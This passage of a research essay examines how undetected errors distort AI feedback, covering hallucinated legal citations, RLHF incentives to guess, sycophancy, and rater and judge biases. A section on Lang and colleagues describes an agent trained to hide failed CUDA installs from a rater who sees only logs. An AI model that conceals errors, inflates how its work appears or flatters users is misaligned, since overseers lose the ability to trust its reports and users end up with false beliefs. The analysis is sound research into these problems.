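| Noland v. Land of the Free (California) | The plaintiff's lawyer, then the opposing lawyers | The appeals court |
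| Nuvola v. Wright (Minnesota) | The lawyers on both sides | The trial court |
| Torres Campos v. Munoz (California) | The lawyers on both sides, then the trial court | The man who lost, on appeal |

In the English case, the barrister denied using AI. The judge concluded that the barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used generative AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The claimant's solicitor had approved the document without checking the cases.

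In the last case in the table, a dispute over custody of a dog, invented cases got from a lawyer's letter into a court order. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that the woman's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing shared custody. The man's lawyer answered the letter without noticing they were fake, then cited them herself in an order she drafted for the judge to sign. The trial court adopted it. The man appealed, arguing that the court had relied on cases that did not exist. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but refused to help him because his own lawyer had written the order.

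Opposing lawyers often have sensible reasons not to check citations. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, many citations support minor, uncontroversial points. Software can check citations in bulk, but a lawyer must then work out whether each apparent error is a fake or a typing mistake, and the client pays for the time. The same trade-off leads ordinary users to leave most answers unchecked.

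Judges have begun to give lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations. In the Noland case, the appeals court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not alerted the court to the fabrications. If more lawyers now check their opponents' citations, the database will grow faster even if the number of fake citations stays the same.

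Attempts to correct the record sometimes introduce new errors. In an Indiana case in Charlotin's database, a man representing himself got the court's permission to file an index verifying his citations, but the index contained more hallucinations. In the Flycatcher case, the opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. The lawyer responsible kept using the same flawed research methods and still failed to check citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

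Judges and their staff make such mistakes too. In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court of Justice quashed a judge's order that contained false quotations from case law.

### What the caught cases reveal about the rest

The number of caught cases can move in the opposite direction to the error rate. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Each version had been the default for free users at some point between 2023 and 2025. Versions based on GPT-3.5 invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for an early GPT-4o model in 2024 and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

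By contrast, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts caught almost nobody when the free model got a quarter of its citations wrong. Since then, many more lawyers have probably started using AI, and judges have learned what to look for. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which are harder to check. The database cannot show how much each change contributed.

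It probably also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to find. A search of a legal database shows whether a case exists and whether the reference belongs to a different case. But someone has to read the opinion to find an altered quotation, a wrong page number or a misdescribed ruling, as the same researchers point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* According to Calvert (2026) in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If assistants stop inventing cases but continue to misdescribe real ones, the number of errors caught could fall while many remain.

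Citation errors also went unnoticed before AI. Lawyers prepare federal appeal briefs with unusual care, but when the Princeton team ran an automated checker on briefs from 2012 to 2021, it found more than ten small mistakes that the human authors had missed, such as a wrong volume number. None of the mistakes was an invented citation.

Published decisions can also leave out much of what the courts found. A study described by Law360 Canada identified 111 Canadian decisions involving fictitious cases. In 54 of them, the court did not specify the fictitious citations, so readers cannot tell exactly what the party had invented.

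Attempts to turn the count of documented incidents into a rate lack a suitable denominator. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a legal software company, compares about 955 documented incidents with roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but most of those cases may have involved no AI-written argument, and the figure counts only incidents that somebody caught. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) argues that hallucinations are probably far more common than reported, since nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers use AI for legal research. I find that plausible, but the share of lawyers who use AI doesn't give an error rate either.

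The same problem affects comparisons between groups of lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms responsible were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may make more of these errors because they have fewer people to check a draft. They may also file a large share of all court documents. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes and how closely others read them.

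Two independent checks of the same filings would give a better estimate of how many contain fake citations. Suppose opposing lawyers find fake citations in 30 filings, law clerks who haven't seen the lawyers' results find them in 20, and 10 filings appear on both lists. The clerks caught a third of the filings that the lawyers caught. If they also caught a third of all the filings with fake citations, there were 60 such filings. The two lists contain 40 different filings, so neither group caught the other 20.

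Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total if some fakes are hard for everyone to spot, which seems likely for misdescribed rulings. Existing court records don't allow even this rough estimate, because whoever finds a fake first usually tells everyone else. Thoroughly checking randomly chosen filings would be simpler but more expensive.

Even when a court exposes an error, the developer may not be able to learn from it. Vaquill found that 466 of the database's 587 US entries involving lawyers listed the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". The court's decision also comes well after the conversation that produced the fake case. Unless the lawyer goes back and reports the mistake, the developer's log of that conversation may end with the lawyer accepting the citation or thanking the assistant for it.

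## Models of how missed errors distort feedback

Logs and court records show that people miss errors, but rarely how the misses affect a developer's figures. Simple models can show the direction of the effect. The worked examples use invented numbers, so they don't indicate how large the effect is in any real product.

### Counting complaints

Suppose a developer compares two models by the share of answers that users flag as wrong. Model B makes more errors than Model A but writes more persuasively, so users catch fewer of its errors.

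| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 10% | 15% |
| Share of wrong answers that users catch | 50% | 20% |
| Share of caught errors that users report | 20% | 20% |
| Answers flagged | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Answers with a missed error | 5% | 12% |

The flagged share is the product of the first three rows. B makes 50% more errors than A but draws 40% fewer complaints, and it leaves its users with more than twice as many false beliefs.

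A makes two-thirds as many errors as B. If users report the same share of the errors they catch in each, B gets fewer complaints whenever its catch rate (the share of its errors that users catch) is less than two-thirds of A's, which here means below 33%. If B made ten times as many errors as A, A's catch rate would have to be more than ten times B's for B to get fewer complaints. Complaint counts are therefore more reliable for telling a bad model from a good one than for choosing between two versions of similar quality.

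Fixing what users complain about can also lower the share of errors that users catch. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 50 obvious errors, of which users catch 80%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Users catch 45 errors and report nine of them. The developer then halves the number of obvious errors. Total errors fall by a quarter, from 100 to 75, but reports fall by almost half, from nine to five, so a developer who relies on reports would overestimate the improvement. Users now catch 33% of errors instead of 45%, though they read just as carefully as before.

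### Comparing two answers

Suppose a rater compares a right answer with a confident wrong one. With probability k, the rater spots the error and picks the right answer. A rater who misses the error picks the wrong answer with probability s, which is above one-half if the wrong answer reads better. The rater therefore picks the wrong answer (1 − k)s of the time, which is 56% if k = 0.2 and s = 0.7.

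Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the formula given earlier, known as the *Bradley–Terry model*. If an answer wins a share w of its comparisons with another, the formula implies a score difference of ln(w/(1 − w)). The wrong answer wins 56% of its comparisons, so its score is higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so it matters whether the raters' mistakes follow a pattern. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) argues that when language models stand in for human raters, the damage depends on how their disagreements with people correlate with the features the reward model uses. If the wrong answers that fool raters tend to sound confident, the reward model may learn to favour a confident tone, even on questions no rater has seen.

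Training can magnify even a small lead like 0.24. The usual method rewards the assistant for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. If λ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/λ), where d is the difference in their scores. Suppose the original model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time and the right one otherwise. With d = 0.24, training raises the wrong answer's share to 35% if λ is 1, and to 83% if λ is 0.1.

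The result also depends heavily on s. If raters who miss the error choose at random, s is 0.5 and the wrong answer wins only 40% of the time, so the right answer gets the higher score. Even with s at 0.7, the wrong answer wins more than half the time only if raters catch fewer than about 29% of errors. Missed errors weaken the reward for accuracy, but they reverse it only if the wrong answer also has some other appeal, such as clearer writing or a more definite conclusion.

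Raters may also catch more errors than ordinary users do, because they compare two answers while a user reads only one. If the two answers contradict each other, the rater can tell that at least one is wrong.

### Why more ratings do not help

With 100 comparisons, the 56% figure would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so the developer could not be sure which answer raters preferred. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error would be half a point, and the developer could be confident that raters preferred the wrong answer.

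Taking a majority vote raises the error rate. If three raters judge each pair independently and each picks the wrong answer 56% of the time, the majority picks it 59% of the time. Voting helps only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction between noise and bias. Independent mistakes around a stable preference average out as the data grow, but a shift in one direction remains. They hypothesise, but have not yet tested, that stressful working conditions shift raters' judgement. In their example, if raters choose an answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, its relative score rises by about 0.12.

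They also show why a large workforce can provide less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, their ratings are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less precise but does not cause the bias, which would persist even if every rater worked alone.

Pooled choices also don't show which raters knew better. Suppose a fifth of raters are experts who always spot the error, and the rest never do. The wrong answer wins 56% of the time, just as it would if every rater had a one-in-five chance of spotting the error. A developer who sees only the 56% cannot tell that it should listen to the minority. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences among raters requires rankings of three or more answers,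 not just choices between two.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) theoretically analyses answers that agree with a user's false belief. It assumes unlimited comparisons and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under those assumptions, the learned scores favour agreement on average exactly when the raters' choices do, as measured by the same logarithm as above. In that case, light training to raise those scores makes the assistant agree more often.

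A few clear defeats can outweigh many narrow wins because the logarithm grows quickly for lopsided results. Suppose a false answer beats each of nine corrections 56% of the time, but beats a tenth, which plainly exposes the error, only 5% of the time. The false answer wins most comparisons, yet its score is slightly below the corrections' average. A developer may therefore gain more from a few corrections that raters find convincing than from many that they barely prefer.

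Shapira and colleagues also checked the theory against public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. When they chose from more answers, the chosen answers agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the others.

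This supports the prediction about training, but it does not show that missed errors caused the higher scores. Some raters may have known an answer was false and still preferred its supportive tone.

### When random mistakes do little harm

Training can work even when the grader makes many mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training in which a grader marks each answer right or wrong and makes random mistakes. The outcome depends on J, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers the grader passes minus the share of right answers it fails. If J is positive, the model still learns to give right answers, but more slowly. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

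When users either approve or reject an answer, J is the catch rate minus the share of right answers they reject. If users catch 20% of errors and reject 2% of right answers, J is 0.18, so learning would be slow but in the right direction.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this on programming tasks by adding random mistakes to the grading. When the grader passed 5% of wrong answers and failed 5% of right ones, the model's best score was 0.89. It was 0.87 with both rates at 30%, and 0.78 with both at 50%, where the grade carried no information about correctness. The test could not have shown a large loss, because so little of the score depended on the grader. Almost all of the settings also had only one training run.

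Users miss some kinds of errors more often than others, however. Suppose they approve 98% of right answers, 90% of subtly wrong ones and 20% of obviously wrong ones. A model trained on this approval does best by giving the right answer when it can produce one. When it can't, a plausible invention earns far more approval than an obvious mistake, so the model learns to invent plausibly. Whether it learns to say "I don't know" instead depends on how users rate that response.

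### Guessing or admitting ignorance

Suppose an answer that the user believes earns 1 point, whether or not it is true. An error that the user catches costs c points, and *hedging*, which means expressing doubt or declining to answer, earns h. The assistant has a probability p of being right. If it guesses, it earns 1 point unless it is wrong and the user notices, which happens with probability (1 − p)k. In that case it loses the point and pays c as well, so on average guessing earns

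1 − (1 − p)k(1 + c).

If p = 0.3, c = 1 and h = 0.5, guessing earns more than hedging whenever k is below about 0.36. At a catch rate of 20%, guessing earns an average of 0.72 points, although the guess is wrong 70% of the time. If users caught every error, guessing would lose an average of 0.4 points.

The same formula gives the lowest chance of being right at which a guess pays better than hedging, with c and h unchanged:

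| Catch rate | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 36% | 31% |
| 25% | 0% |

When users catch less than 25% of errors, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher on average than an admission of not knowing. Participants in several of the experiments on AI advice caught less than 25% of errors, though the questions were chosen to be hard for them.

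A developer could try to discourage guessing by penalizing caught errors more heavily. At a catch rate of 20%, the penalty c would have to rise from 1 to about 2.6 before hedging scored higher than guessing in this example. Hedging would also score higher at that catch rate if users gave an honest "I don't know" 0.8 points instead of 0.5. But a user who has not noticed the error sees a choice between a useful answer and no answer, and has little reason to prefer no answer.

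The model leaves out the value of a partial answer. An assistant can say which part it is sure of, give a likely range or suggest where to look, and users may rate that almost as highly as a full answer. The model also assumes that one rating affects only one kind of question. A user who catches a serious error may trust the assistant's other answers less, so the error would hurt the assistant more than the one lost rating does.

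### How benchmarks reward guessing

A model can also learn to guess even if its graders catch every error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know".

On a benchmark with reliable reference answers, the grader catches every false answer but does not penalise it. In the formula above, the catch rate is 100% and c and h are both zero, so guessing earns p on average and declining earns nothing.

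Kalai and colleagues first made the case in a 2025 OpenAI paper that examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but judging by its scale, an admission might score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Some of the ten also used language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a wrong answer as right, so their catch rate may be slightly below 100%.

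The tendency to invent facts starts earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that if 20% of such facts appear only once in the training text, a model whose probabilities match the text will get at least about 20% of them wrong. This holds even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say it does not know, but ordinary benchmark scores give developers a reason not to.

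They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining to answer earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on SimpleQA with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. On the ordinary test, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring rule was included in the questions, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

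Penalizing wrong answers works only if the grader catches them. If users catch 20% of errors and reward the rest as correct answers, a penalty of 9 means that guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, rather than the 90% that would apply if every error were caught. With a penalty of 3, guessing always raises the expected score. Better scoring can therefore remove the incentive to guess in benchmarks but leave it in place wherever developers train on user approval.

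Both explanations can be true at once, and a tendency to guess is not enough evidence to tell which one produced it. Training runs that differ only in the source of the reward can distinguish between them.

### Raters who see only part of the work

In the models so far, raters either spot an error or miss it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who know they might be missing something. An AI agent does a task and sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these judgements as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to produce work that looks good to the rater.

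Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes the rater overestimate its work more than a reference agent would, and looks better as a result. In *overjustification*, the agent makes the rater underestimate its work less than the reference agent would, but does worse work to achieve this. They compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater's beliefs, and the definition does not require intent.

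In the main example, an agent must install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can run the installation with a command that hides error messages. Hiding a failure subtracts another r points, because the rater dislikes concealment.

If a hidden installation fails, the log shows only that the drivers work. The log would look the same if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Suppose r is 5 and the rater, seeing this log, thinks there is a 40% chance of a hidden failure:

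| What happened after the drivers | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | 1 | −3 |
| CUDA failed and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid it | −9 | −3 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it looks better to the rater than the open one. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors if CUDA is likely enough to install that trying is worthwhile. In general, this happens whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater's choices, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at the predicted level of suspicion.

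More suspicion does not solve the problem. At 60%, the agent no longer gains by hiding failures, but the rater now values stopping after the drivers at −5. If CUDA has only a 20% chance of installing, the best choice is to stop, which is worth 1. The agent instead tries the installation with the log on, even though that is worth −1 on average, because an open failure looks better to the rater than silence. This is overjustification, and in another of their examples the agent fills the log with details the rater does not want, just to prove that it did the work.

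Lang and colleagues' theorem covers cases in which the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not truly the best. Compared with truly optimal behaviour that does not look best, the best-looking behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the rater, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest learned score. It also assumes that the rater works out expected values and chooses between them as in the Bradley–Terry model. They acknowledge that real people do not do this and cannot form beliefs about every detail of a complex task. They expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

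In a chat, the user can read the whole answer but may not know whether it is true. Suppose a rater values a right answer at 1, a wrong one at −1 and an admission of ignorance at 0.5, but cannot tell which answers are right. If the assistant's good record on other questions leads the rater to believe that 90% of its confident answers are right, the rater will value any confident answer at 0.8. The assistant then gets a higher rating for guessing than for admitting ignorance, even when its guess has a 30% chance of being right and a true expected value of −0.4.

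Lang and colleagues tested a correction that gave the learning method information about what the rater could see and what the rater believed. In three of four simulated cases, it produced the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted. To use the correction, a developer would also have to know each rater's beliefs, which is much harder outside a simulation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler approach for some cases, which is to train the reward model only on what the rater saw, not the full record.

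The problem matters more in practice as assistants do longer tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the same result and notes that human evaluators may lack the time and capacity to assess everything an agent did.

### When the distortion is small

Complaint counts rank models correctly if users catch and report the same share of each model's errors, or if those shares differ less than the error rates do. This is most plausible for two models that write in a similar style and make similar kinds of mistakes, and least plausible after a change that makes answers more fluent or removes the obvious errors.

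Feedback can still reward guessing when users catch the same share of errors in every model. If that share were 20%, the developer could rank the models correctly and still train each of them to guess, because a guess would score 0.72 points and admitting to not knowing the answer would score 0.5.

A second signal that does not depend on the user can reduce both problems. Suppose the developer checks a random share of answers, finds every error in them and penalises each as heavily as an error caught by a user. In the guessing example, hedging becomes the better choice once the developer checks about 20% of answers. If the penalty for each error found in a check is 9 points instead of 1, checking about 3% is enough. Checks can therefore change the incentive without covering most answers, provided that the penalty is high and the checks are accurate.

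For code or mathematics, the second signal can come from automatic tests or a proof checker. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours wrong answers, the developer has misspecified the test and can correct it. For advice, the signal might come from asking users again after they have seen the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) develops this idea by simulating those consequences during training. Hindsight helps only if the consequences reveal the error, as they probably would for someone who took a job after reading a false account of the employer. A person who read a false account of a medieval battle probably wouldn't find out.

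The checks also have to cover the questions on which users miss errors. If a developer audits only arithmetic and code, it will penalise guesses there, but the tenant's opinion will still determine the score for a guess about an obscure tenancy rule.

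## Studies of what raters reward when they cannot check the facts

Missed errors push training towards wrong answers only if raters who miss an error also prefer the wrong answer, perhaps because it reads well or looks thorough. Some researchers have looked for such preferences by changing the wording of answers and comparing the ratings. Others have analysed large collections of votes to find which features the winning answers share. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets without choosing the features in advance. They found that a few features, all easy to describe in words, accounted for most of the pattern in raters' choices.

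### Assertive answers and unmarked errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. The models wrote some answers without hidden instructions and others with instructions to be cautious and uncertain, to be assertive and persuasive, to use simple language or to use complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, a second rated the answers' quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

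These are the shares of answers marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked less than a third as many in them. Counting every mark as correct, they caught at most 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary answers and 9% in assertive ones. Complex language had no such effect, as crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, even though the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

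The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do it. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median worker made more than £13 an hour, so that worker had under three minutes to check each pair for seven kinds of error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that hurried raters rely on superficial features, and that a forced choice hides how unsure they are.

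However, the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the crowdworkers were not looking for the same errors in both kinds of answer. The errors in assertive answers may have been harder to find for reasons other than tone. The researchers also knew what result they expected when they marked the reference errors.

Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer seems to have influenced how they judged its facts. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues showed them some answers that belonged to a different question. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make its facts false.

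Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and quality. Refusals lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded much. Some crowdworkers marked errors as well as scoring quality, and for almost every kind of error, their quality scores were more closely related to the errors than the scores from people who only rated quality. Some raters may therefore overlook faults unless asked to look for them, though looking for faults may also make people give them more weight.

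### Raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty

Cautious answers got the lowest quality scores in the experiment, while assertive ones scored only slightly above ordinary ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) later found the same asymmetry by counting expressions of certainty and doubt in existing preference data. Raters disfavoured expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected. A reward model followed a similar pattern, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added certainty 0.82. Answers seem to do best when they state a claim without saying how certain it is.

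Newer reward models still penalize doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that an unbiased model should score a right answer stated plainly at least as high as a right answer with doubt, followed by a wrong answer with doubt and then a wrong answer stated plainly. When the right answer was worded with doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

This part of the 2023 result is therefore well supported. The claim that assertive wording alone makes people miss errors has less support, since experiments on readers' beliefs have not cleanly isolated the effect of wording either.

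### Citations that do not support the claim

Readers who cannot judge a claim may check whether it has a source. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks on a public website. Visitors asked their own questions and chose the better of two answers, each from a different unnamed model with web search.

The researchers analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, adding a term for each feature of interest. The predicted chance that answer A wins is

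1/(1 + e^−(a − b + γd)),

where a and b are the general strengths of the two models, d is A's lead over B on the feature in standard deviations, and γ is the feature's coefficient. If γ is zero, the feature makes no difference. Suppose the models are equally strong and A leads by one standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.29 then gives A a 57.2% chance of winning, and a coefficient of 0.27 gives it 56.7%.

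Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.27 for the number of citations that were irrelevant to the claim beside them and 0.29 for the number that supported it. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

The two figures may not be as close as they look. A language model sorted the citations, and only for about 800 conversations. Some of the "irrelevant" sources were on a related topic or differed only subtly from the claim, so a voter would have had to read closely to notice the mismatch. Longer answers also tend to contain more citations of every kind, and voters favoured longer answers. The researchers appear to have analysed length and citation support separately, so some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may be a preference for length.

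Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse with voters than other answers, and those that cited social media or community sites did slightly better. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found cases where the Wikipedia article was too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events.

### Why researchers' votes look different

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar comparison with scientific questions and got a different result. Their 102 initial raters were researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim had a coefficient of −0.154. These raters seem to have noticed bad citations and marked answers down for them.

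In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. They also reanalysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller set in which annotators with doctoral-level training compared answers to research questions. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. Eight citations to eight different papers score 3 on their measure, while eight citations split evenly between two papers score 1. In both sets, people preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations.

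To make the results comparable, the table shows how many percentage points a lead of one standard deviation adds to an answer's chance of winning. For the first two rows, I converted the published coefficients by assuming that both answers were otherwise equally likely to win.

| Votes and analysis | More citations | Citations that do not support the claim | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues | +5.2 | +6.7 (irrelevant only) | +8.3 |
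| SciArena, Zhao and colleagues | +1.0 | −3.8 (irrelevant or contradicting) | +3.5 |
| SciArena, Hou and colleagues | −3.5 | Not measured | −1.2 (could be chance) |
| ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues | −6.5 | Not measured | +21.4 |

The second and third rows draw on overlapping votes, but the effect of having more citations changes sign between them, probably because the two analyses hold different things constant. When two answers have equally diverse citations but one has more, the extra citations mostly repeat the same papers. Readers can dislike that repetition and still like an answer that cites more papers.

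The gap between Search Arena and SciArena probably has more to do with the voters. Anyone could vote in Search Arena on any subject, while SciArena's voters were researchers who knew the literature and were trained in the task. Zhao and colleagues also removed bold text and bullet points, so voters had fewer surface features to judge.

How much citations matter to people also depends on the subject. In Search Arena, the number of citations made the most difference for requests for analysis and no clear difference for practical guidance, such as debugging. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked people which of two sentences needed a citation more. People chose a medical sentence over a vaguely worded one 76% of the time.

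Hou and colleagues also found that ResearchQA annotators penalised mismatched citations by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A mismatch means that a citation number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or that an entry in the list has no number in the text. A reader can spot this without opening a source, so the penalty does not show that these annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims. Zhao and colleagues provide the evidence that experts do check this. An ordinary user's thumbs-up is more like a vote in Search Arena than an expert's rating.

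### Length, formatting and public leaderboards

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, jointly estimated the effects of formatting, length and language on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two unnamed models. An answer that led its rival by one standard deviation in bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. The same lead in length raised the odds by 8%, and in varied vocabulary by 17%, the largest stable effect. These effects are small for any single vote. In an even match, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%.

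Bold text mattered more when people voted after a single question (16%) than after a longer conversation (3%). People who have seen more of a model may rely less on how its answers look, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways, because users decide whether to continue.

Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, since it may be more complete or easier to judge. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people evaluated medium-length answers more accurately than short ones, though long answers brought no comparable gain. The Search Arena voters seem to have had some sense that extra length is not always useful, since length affected their votes about half as much when they wanted a simple fact.

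Leaderboards such as LMArena and Compar:IA now offer *style control*. They add terms for length and formatting to the formula above, then rank models by the strengths that remain after removing those effects. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Adjusting the rankings for style may not make them more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings from their own data with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the 38 models on both lists, the correlation was 0.72 before they adjusted for formatting and 0.70 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they also adjusted for length and language, it fell to 0.64. Formatting may sway voters less than critics fear, or better models may also format their answers better, in which case adjusting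 for style removes some of the effect of quality too.

Style control also doesn't adjust for false statements themselves. If two answers have the same length and layout but one contains an invented date, the adjustment doesn't change the votes for that answer.

### Language models as judges

Developers now often use language models in place of human raters, either as reward models or as judges that choose between two answers. These models don't get tired or rush, but they share some human biases and exaggerate others.

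Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of rewritten answers. For each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, then rewrote that version to remove the added feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges.

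The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. They agreed with people most about structure, because people also liked lists.

The reward models may have learned some of this from mild preferences in their training data. In a sample of that data, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. A reward model that turns a slight preference into a consistent one will pick jargon far more often than people do. But different people labelled the training data and judged the rewritten pairs, so part of the gap may be a difference between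 the two groups.

Judges can also penalise expressions of doubt. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama 3 model compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. The judge favoured GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time as they stood, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added expressions of doubt to them, a drop that more than erased the stronger model's advantage.

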